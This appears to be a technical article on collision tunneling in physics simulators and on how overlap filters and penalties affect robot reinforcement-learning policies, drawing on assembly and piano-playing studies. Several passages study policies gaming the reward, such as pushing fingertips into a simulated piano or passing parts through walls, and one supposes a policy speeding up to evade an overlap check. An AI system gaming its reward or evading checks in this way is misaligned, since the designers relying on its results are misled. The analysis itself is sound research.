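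The option covers planes, spheres, capsules, ellipsoids, cylinders, boxes and convex meshes, and it requires MuJoCo's default method for convex collisions. It doesn't support height fields, signed distance fields or flexes (MuJoCo's flexible bodies). It therefore gives no extra protection against a walking robot pushing a foot through terrain stored as a height field.

MuJoCo also predicts each shape's path from its velocity at the start of the step, so the option can't catch an object that gains its speed during the step. If the ball rests 10 mm in front of the wall and a bat sends it off at 20 m/s, it moves 40 mm in a 2 ms step and passes completely through the wall.

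MuJoCo's "gap" setting does not protect against tunneling. Since version 3.9.0, it has added contacts to the list for objects that come within a set distance of each other, but these contacts produce no force, so they don't slow the objects down. They are useful for custom code and for simulating adhesion.

### Newton's detection gap

Newton's gap does help to prevent tunneling, because the solver can use the contacts once the surfaces meet. If *H* is the time between collision tests, two shapes with gaps *g*_A and *g*_B can't cross the detection zone unnoticed as long as their closing speed satisfies

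*v* ≤ (*g*_A + *g*_B)/*H*.

PhysX has a similar setting, the contact offset. According to NVIDIA, the default is 0.02 per shape in metric units, so PhysX starts to generate contacts when two shapes are 4 cm apart. The table shows the highest closing speed that each distance covers:

| Detection distance for a pair | 60 tests per second | 240 tests per second | 600 tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
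| 200 mm (Newton's default) | 12 m/s | 48 m/s | 120 m/s |
| 40 mm (PhysX's default) | 2.4 m/s | 9.6 m/s | 24 m/s |
| 20 mm (Newton with gaps of 1 cm) | 1.2 m/s | 4.8 m/s | 12 m/s |

The tip of the 60 cm link that turns at 10 radians per second moves at 6 m/s, so it travels 100 mm between tests at 60 tests per second. Newton's default distance is large enough to cover that movement, but 40 mm is too small.

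A large fixed gap makes the broad phase less selective. The ball fits into a box 20 mm wide. With 100 mm added on every side, the box is 220 mm wide and has 1,331 times the volume. A box that covers only the ball's motion during one step would be 70 mm long and have 3.5 times the volume. If 20 small objects lie in a bowl 20 cm across, they are all within Newton's default distance of each other, so all 190 pairs produce contacts even if only a few objects touch.

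For meshes, the gap, which is meant to catch fast objects, also depends on the signed distance field. Newton's guidance is to extend the field beyond the mesh by at least the sum of the shape's margin and gap. The default padding of 5 cm is too small for this, since the default gap alone is 10 cm. Increasing the padding to 10 cm makes the grid coarser unless the user also adds cells. For the 30 cm container with 64 cells, the cells grow from 6.25 to 7.8 mm, and the chance of losing a 2 mm wall rises from 68% to 74%.

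Following Newton's advice to increase the gap against tunneling has no effect with its MuJoCo solver in the default configuration. That solver always sets MuJoCo's gap to zero because, according to Newton, a larger value would reduce the quality of the contacts. Shorter steps still help, and so does switching to Newton's own collision code.

A proposed addition to Newton would adjust the detection distance to each object's speed. In *Add support for speculative contacts* (April 2026), the developer nvtw described this method, called speculative contacts, as the easiest way to get a decent amount of continuous detection while keeping the code simple. The simulator would estimate how far each shape can move before the next collision test, including rotation, and widen its search by that distance up to a limit. The draft documentation's example sets the limit to 0.5 m, which together with the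 default gaps would cover closing speeds up to 42 m/s at 60 tests per second. The option would be off by default and would add no computation unless turned on.

The proposal was still a draft later that month. An automated code review had reported that one version computed the approach speed with the wrong sign, which would have widened the search for objects moving apart instead of those about to collide. A protection like this needs tests with approaching, separating and rotating objects, because a scene in which nothing tunnels doesn't show that it works.

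### PhysX and the graphics processor

Besides setting the contact offset, PhysX users can turn on speculative detection for individual bodies, which increases a body's offset according to its velocity. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision* includes sample code that turns it on for an object with a signed distance field and raises that object's contact offset to 0.1.

The main form of continuous collision detection is more thorough, but users have to enable it both for the scene and for the pairs of objects it should cover. If it runs several passes per step, a fast object can hit the same obstacle more than once in that step. By default, PhysX reports only the first impact as a new contact, so a reward that subtracts points for each impact would not count the others unless the designer requests reports of them.

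Continuous collision detection, the stronger option, is poorly suited to robot training, which often runs thousands of simulations at once on a GPU. NVIDIA's *GPU Rigid Bodies* lists it among the features that PhysX still computes on the CPU, and the same applies to Isaac Lab when it runs on PhysX. The contact offset doesn't have this drawback because contact generation runs on the GPU.

When PhysX runs on a graphics processor, it can also lose contacts that it has correctly detected. It reserves a fixed amount of memory for contacts in advance. If there are too many to fit, it prints a warning and discards the rest, which can let objects pass through each other. The default sizes are generally sufficient for about 10,000 rigid bodies, but a scene with 4,096 robots of 30 parts each has 122,880. Increasing the contact offset to prevent tunneling adds more contacts, so it can exceed the memory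 limit and cause tunneling elsewhere in the scene. NVIDIA recommends raising the limit when collisions look wrong, and notes that signed distance fields produce especially many contacts.

### The options side by side

| Option | On by default? | On the graphics processor? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo: speculative flag | Apparently not | Not stated in the manual | Planes, simple shapes and convex meshes |
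| Newton: gap, with its own collision code | Yes, 0.1 m per shape | Yes | All types of shape, up to the speed the gap allows |
| Newton: gap, with MuJoCo's collision detection | No, always zero | No effect | Nothing |
| PhysX: contact offset | Yes, 0.02 per shape | Yes | Pairs that PhysX tests, up to the speed the offset allows |
| PhysX: speculative detection | No | NVIDIA's example uses it in a scene with graphics-processor settings | Bodies for which the user enables it |
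| PhysX: main continuous detection | No | No | Pairs for which the user enables it |

The manuals describe the slowdown from these options but give no measurements. Developers evidently consider it large enough to matter. In 2024, Unity reduced the default contact distance in one of its physics packages to 0.01 m for better performance, and included a note for users who then see tunneling. The slowdown also depends on the scene. A velocity-based option adds little work when most objects are slow, but early in training a policy often moves a robot's limbs fast and at random. The useful measurement would be training steps per second with the option on and off, for the same robot and policy.

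### Failures that all of these options leave in place

None of these options corrects a wrong collision shape. A ball still stops at the rim of a cup that the simulator has replaced with its convex hull, and a hand still passes through a wall that is missing from a distance field. Running the simulation on a graphics processor can make the shapes less accurate. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* gives a limit of 64 vertices and 64 faces for convex hulls on a graphics processor, and warns that these hulls can match a detailed mesh poorly.

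According to NVIDIA's collision guide, a distance field may not represent walls thinner than about twice its grid spacing. The guide suggests a resolution of around 250 for most objects. For the 30 cm container, this gives 1.2 mm cells, so any wall thinner than about 2.4 mm is at risk, including the container's own 2 mm wall. NVIDIA's rule is stricter than the earlier calculation, which required only one layer of grid points inside the wall, and it is safer for slanted or curved walls.

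MuJoCo's speculative flag widens the boxes and spheres used to find possible collisions, but it doesn't override the filters that exclude neighbouring parts or incompatible groups from collision checks. If a filter lets a robot's legs pass through each other, they can still do so at any speed with the flag on.

Steady force is the remaining problem. MuJoCo blends the target acceleration with *a*₀, the acceleration without the obstacle. If the target has a weight of 0.9, a part under constant load comes to rest at a depth of

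|*r*| = 0.1 *a*₀ / (0.9 *k*).

With the stiffness *k* at 2,500 per second squared, gravity alone presses an object 0.4 mm into the floor. A motor that pushes 30 times as hard presses a part 13 mm in. If the part has a rounded tip like the ball's, that depth puts it just past the middle of the 5 mm wall, so it would come out at the back. The part can sink in so slowly that a speculative contact has almost no approach speed to remove.

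## Does preventing or penalising overlap change what policies learn?

Designers can also deal with overlap during training by using a simulator that makes it impossible, discarding episodes in which it occurs, or reducing the reward when it occurs. Most experiments involve robotic assembly, where a peg often has less than a millimetre of room in its hole and a small overlap can decide whether it goes in. In simulation, policies learned faster or succeeded more often with these remedies. That doesn't prove that policies trained without them had been exploiting overlap, and researchers have rarely tested the remedies themselves on real robots.

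### The same task in two simulators

In *Midas*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) built a robot simulator on Incremental Potential Contact, the barrier method that keeps surfaces from crossing. They trained a policy in it to put a peg in a hole, then repeated the training in PyBullet with the same settings. The cylindrical peg had a radius of 35 mm and the hole had a radius of 40 mm, leaving a 5 mm gap all round. The policy observed only the peg's position and chose the gripper's speed in three directions. It earned reward for moving down inside the container, plus 100 to 200 points for reaching the target depth, with a larger bonus for getting there sooner.

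After about 20 rounds of training, the policy succeeded in over 90% of tests in Midas, compared with about 75% in PyBullet. After 30 rounds, the researchers ran 200 tests and plotted the peg's final position in each successful one. An upright peg fits into the hole only if its centre is within 5 mm of the hole's centre. All the Midas insertions were within that range. In PyBullet, 95% of the final positions were outside it, so the peg must have been partly inside the wall.

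The PyBullet policy was rewarded as much for pushing the peg into the wall as for putting it in the hole, because the task counted as complete at a certain depth regardless of the peg's horizontal position. But it succeeded less often than the policy trained in Midas, and a useful shortcut should have made it succeed more often, so the overlap looks more like an error that training didn't correct than an exploit the policy learned.

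PyBullet's collision margin of 1 mm can't explain the overlap, because a margin keeps the peg further from the wall. The gripper may have pressed the peg sideways harder than the contact could resist, or PyBullet's version of the container may have had the wrong shape. Running the PyBullet policy in Midas would show whether it needed the overlap to succeed. Chen and colleagues don't report this test or any test on a real robot.

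Another experiment used a peg with a radius of 39 mm, which left only 1 mm of room. After 20 rounds of training, the Midas policy succeeded in 85% of 100 tests and the PyBullet policy in 2%. The margin matters here because it takes up all the available room, so the result is weak evidence of how overlap affects learning.

The margin also explains the result of a test in which a gripper lowered a beam into a notch 10 mm wide. In Midas, the gripper inserted beams 5, 9 and 9.9 mm thick, but in PyBullet it inserted only the 5 mm beam. The 9 mm beam has 0.5 mm of room on each side, half the margin. Inserting a USB stick into its port also failed in PyBullet, even with a detailed convex decomposition of both parts. These errors block a correct movement, so a policy gains nothing from them.

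In one test, a gripper closed on a cup with walls about 2 mm thick. In PyBullet, one finger went through the wall, and the cup stayed on the gripper when it opened. In Midas, the gripper held the cup without any overlap, even at ten times the force. A policy rewarded for not dropping cups would benefit from pushing a finger through the wall, but Chen and colleagues used preset motor commands in this test and didn't train a policy.

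### Discarding episodes and reducing their reward

Preventing all overlap takes a lot of computation, so Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, kept an ordinary simulator and changed how the policy learned from it. They trained a robot arm to insert pegs in Isaac Gym, using the distance-field contacts that Narang and colleagues had developed for *Factory*. Some overlap is unavoidable in such a simulator, they write, especially at real-time speed. Their program handles it as follows:

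1. It samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg.
2. For each point, it finds the closest point on the surface of the socket, the part with the hole.
3. Among the sampled points that are inside the socket's solid material, it takes the greatest depth, *d*.
4. If *d* is more than 1 mm, the program leaves the episode's total reward out of the policy update.
5. Otherwise it multiplies the total reward by 1 − tanh(*d*/*ε*), where *ε* sets how quickly the weight falls.

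If *ε* is also 1 mm, the weights are:

| Greatest depth | Weight | Unweighted reward needed to match a clean episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1.00 | 1.0 times as much |
| 0.1 mm | 0.90 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 mm | 0.54 | 1.9 times |
| 1 mm | 0.24 | 4.2 times |

The weight penalises overlap but doesn't prevent it. If pushing the peg 0.1 mm into the wall raises the total reward by 20%, the policy still benefits from doing so.

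The multiplication also works only for positive rewards. A weight of 0.5 turns a total of −10 into −5, so the policy would get a higher reward by overlapping. The main reward in this experiment was the negative logarithm of the peg's average distance from its target position, which is positive for any distance under a metre if the program measures in metres.

Tang and colleagues trained policies with both the filter and the weight, with each alone, and with neither, then tested each policy in 5,000 simulated trials. The policy trained with both succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials, depending on how much overlap they allowed in a success. The other three never exceeded 40%.

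The policy trained without either measure had a success rate of at most 40%, even when insertions with deep overlap counted. If it had been exploiting overlap, that rate should have been high, and it should have dropped when only clean insertions counted. Exploiting overlap should also have been easy, because the success test, as the paper prints it, required the peg's height to be within 3 mm of the target but allowed an error of up to 10 cm in a separate distance measure. A peg that sank into solid material beside the hole could have passed. So the remedy helped the policy learn to insert pegs at all, in addition to removing false successes.

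The paper doesn't explain why the two measures work so much better together. The filter alone stops the policy from learning from badly overlapping episodes but doesn't penalise them. The weight alone discourages deep overlap by giving it a score close to zero, but the policy still learns from episodes in which the physics was wrong. Each measure therefore makes up for a weakness in the other, though this hardly accounts for a jump from 40% to 85%. Chance may have played a part, since the trials' five random seeds apparently varied only the tests, and one unlucky training run could have lowered a version's score.

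The 1 mm threshold is also generous, since the gap between the real pegs and their holes was only 0.5 to 0.6 mm. Only the weight discourages overlaps below the threshold, and it is unclear whether the weight depends on the greatest depth of overlap, as the text describes, or the mean depth, as a table in the appendix does.

### Fingertips inside the piano

In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World*, Zeulner, Crämer and colleagues (2025) trained a robot hand in MuJoCo to play simple tunes with three of its fingers. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 if the hand presses every required key and no others. At each step, the policy received an extra 0.5 points if there was no collision or if only the fingertips touched the piano.

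The F1 score rose quickly with this collision term and slowly without it, though the slower version caught up about two thirds of the way through training and ended at the same level. Zeulner and colleagues explain that without the term, the policies at first exploited MuJoCo's soft contacts by forcing the fingertips into the piano, and took much longer to learn to use them properly.

This exploit disappeared on its own because playing properly scored better. The collision term sped up learning without changing the final strategy. More training would instead reinforce an exploit that scores better than any legitimate solution. A designer who sees overlap early in training can't tell which kind of exploit it is without continuing the run or adding a penalty.

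The reward term doesn't measure how far a fingertip has sunk into a key, so the policy earns the full 0.5 points as long as only the fingertip touches the piano. It loses them when another part of the finger hits the piano, which probably happens once the tip has sunk in far enough. Zeulner and colleagues didn't compare the two versions on the real hand.

The researchers did test a different change on the real hand. In simulation, a finger that slid sideways could press the neighbouring key or get stuck between two keys. Real keys don't behave this way, so the researchers put thin fixed walls between the simulated white keys, which forced the policy to lift a finger before moving it. Policies trained with and without the walls both scored 0.946 in simulation. On the real piano, training with the walls raised the score from 0.840 to 0.881 and reduced the drop in score between simulation and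 reality from 11.2% to 6.8%. Although a real keyboard has no walls between its keys, adding them to the simulation corrected the effect of a contact error that didn't show up in the simulated score.

### What happens on a real robot

Tang and colleagues' complete system worked well on a real robot arm. It inserted pegs in 46 of 60 attempts, put gears on their shafts in 37 of 40, and plugged in electrical connectors, which it hadn't trained on, in 17 of 20. Most failures occurred because the part slipped in the gripper or wedged in the hole. A policy trained with the overlap filter and weight can therefore transfer to a real robot, but these results don't show that either measure was necessary, because the researchers tested the versions without them only in simulation. The system also included a new alignment reward, a training schedule that gradually raised the peg's starting height, and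 a method for correcting position errors on the real arm.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Tac2Real*. They trained a robot to insert an 8 mm peg by touch, using a fingertip sensor in which a camera tracks dots on a soft gel. They simulated the gel with a version of Incremental Potential Contact. For comparison, they trained a policy with TacSL, an older program that calculates the touch signal from the overlap between the object and the gel.

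In simulation, the two policies had nearly equal success rates, 77.6% and 78.9%. On the real robot, the policy trained with the overlap-free gel inserted the peg in 55 of 60 attempts (91.7%), while the TacSL policy succeeded in 15%. The real test used smaller starting angles, which may be why the policy trained with the overlap-free gel did better there than in simulation. Yan and colleagues attribute TacSL's low score to the large difference between its simulated touch signals and the real ones.

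Only the gel was free of overlap in this experiment. The peg and the hole were still simulated in Isaac Lab, where they could overlap, so the result is more about simulating the sensor realistically than about preventing overlap during insertion. A better contact model also wasn't enough by itself. Without calibrating the friction and stiffness in Isaac Lab against recordings from the real robot, the success rate fell from 91.7% to 25%.

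Because two policies can score nearly the same in simulation and differ sixfold on a robot, the gap between 75% and 90% in the older *Midas* test is weak evidence of which policy would work better in reality.

Other recent projects have reached high success rates without penalising overlap. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in Isaac Lab with the contact methods from *Factory*. Their reward has separate terms for sideways position, rotation and depth, and gives full credit for depth only when the peg is aligned with the hole. It also penalises large or abrupt movements, but has no term for overlap.

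Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Precise Assembly*, corrected the collision shapes instead. With mjfit, their tool for building exact convex assemblies, they trained in 12,288 simulated worlds at once, each of which could hold a different assembly. The policy had no camera or force sensor and had to find the hole from the way contact disturbed the arm's joints. The table gives the results of these projects on real robots:

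| Policy | Treatment of overlap | Clearance | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Filter and weight | 0.5–0.6 mm for pegs | 100 of 120 |
| Bronars and colleagues | Exact convex shapes | 0.5–1.5 mm per side | 173 of 237 |
| Ma and colleagues, with force sensing | No term in the reward | 0.02 mm | 75 of 80 |
| Ma and colleagues, without force sensing | No term in the reward | 0.02 mm | 45 of 80 |

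The remedies can't be ranked by these success rates, because the tasks were too different. For example, Bronars and colleagues didn't tell their policy where the hole was, while Ma and colleagues measured its position beforehand. But the last two rows come from the same robot and parts, and force sensing alone raised the success rate from 56% to 94%. There is no similar comparison for an overlap penalty, so nobody knows how much one would help. *SPARR* (2026) reports that simulation-trained assembly policies usually succeed up to about 80% of the time on real robots, and makes up the shortfall with further training on the real robot.

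A penalty may also have little left to do if the simulator already keeps overlap small. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, measured the average overlap while a peg 50 mm wide slid into a tight hole in MuJoCo, in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and in their own simulator:

| Clearance | MuJoCo | Isaac Sim | CRISP, most accurate shapes and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 mm | 0.76 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.04 mm |
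| 0.10 mm | 1.35 mm | 0.02 mm | 0.03 mm |
| 0.05 mm | 1.33 mm | insertion failed | 0.04 mm |

None of the three prevents overlap completely. In MuJoCo, the average overlap at the tightest clearance was 27 times the clearance. If training used the same setup, a 1 mm filter would discard many episodes. In Isaac Sim, an overlap of 0.05 mm would pass the filter and reduce the reward by only about 5% (with *ε* at 1 mm). This may be one reason Ma and colleagues did well without a penalty, since Isaac Lab uses the same physics engine.

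The comparison is limited because Lee and colleagues represented both parts in MuJoCo with signed distance fields, and exact convex pieces could give a very different figure. Their test also used very low friction and included no policy that might learn to press the peg against the wall.

### What each remedy misses

A simulator that rules out overlap gives the strongest protection, since a policy trained in it can't push a peg through a wall at any speed. But it can't correct errors in the collision meshes themselves. If a mesh lacks a hole or has one that is too wide, the policy will learn to use the wrong shape without ever causing an overlap.

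Exact shapes prevent a different set of errors. In MuJoCo, Bronars and colleagues dropped a centred peg from 1 mm above a hole with 0.1 mm of clearance, representing the hole in several ways. With the default settings of V-HACD, CoACD and MuJoCo's distance fields, the peg stopped on the rim or jammed. With the team's exact pieces, it fell in cleanly. MuJoCo's contacts remain soft even with exact shapes, so a strong motor can still push the peg into the wall. The researchers limited this risk for the policy they used on the real robot by penalising joint speeds and motor torques above a sixth of the hardware's limits in the later part of its training. They also varied the softness of the contacts between episodes, so a trick that worked at only one softness would have failed in many of them.

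Discarding episodes in which parts overlap by more than a threshold wastes data, and if nearly every early attempt exceeds it, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. The threshold also has to suit the task. A limit of 1 mm is about twice the clearance of the pegs Tang and colleagues used, but 50 times that of the tightest parts in *InsertAnything*.

How well a penalty works depends on how the program measures overlap. In *IndustReal*, the program tests points on the peg against the socket. If it spread 1,000 points over the surface of a peg 16 mm wide and 50 mm long, they would be about 1.7 mm apart. A narrow ridge of the socket could stick into the peg between the points without being penalised. Testing points on both parts would catch more of these cases.

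In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) go further by replacing some contact forces with a penalty. They record a person guiding a robot through the task, then replay the recording in simulation to find which parts of the objects need to touch. Only these parts collide physically. They represent the rest as spheres that produce no contact force, and subtract reward when a sphere overlaps another object. Severe overlap ends the episode.

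This saves a lot of computation, but only the lost reward and the early ending keep those parts from passing through each other. The distance from the sphere's centre to the surface also has to be negative inside an object. Otherwise, a sphere whose centre is more than one radius below the surface would count as clear of the object.

Filters and penalties can both react only to overlap that exists when the program checks for it. Suppose a robot must put a 20 mm wide block into a box with 2 mm thick walls, and the policy pushes the block through the side. At the end of the episode, the block lies in the box without touching the wall. Tang and colleagues describe one overlap check per episode. If that check comes at the end, the overlap depth is zero, the weight is 1 and the policy gets its full reward.

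Checking at every time step catches this if the block moves slowly. By the formula for tunneling, the block and the wall overlap along 22 mm of the block's path. At 0.3 m/s and 120 steps per second, the block moves 2.5 mm per step, so at least eight checks in a row find an overlap. Above 2.6 m/s, it can cross between two checks, and the depth record then shows no overlap. A penalty could then make matters worse by giving the policy a reason to push the block through the wall fast enough to avoid detection.

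As with the agent that walks through a locked door, the program can detect these passes only from the path. For the box, it could record where the block crosses the plane of the opening and count a success only if the block went through the opening. This takes very little computation, but the designer has to write such a rule for every task. A more general method runs a continuous collision test between each pair of successive positions to detect crossings, without changing how the objects move. An episode with a crossing can then go through the same filter as one with a deep overlap.
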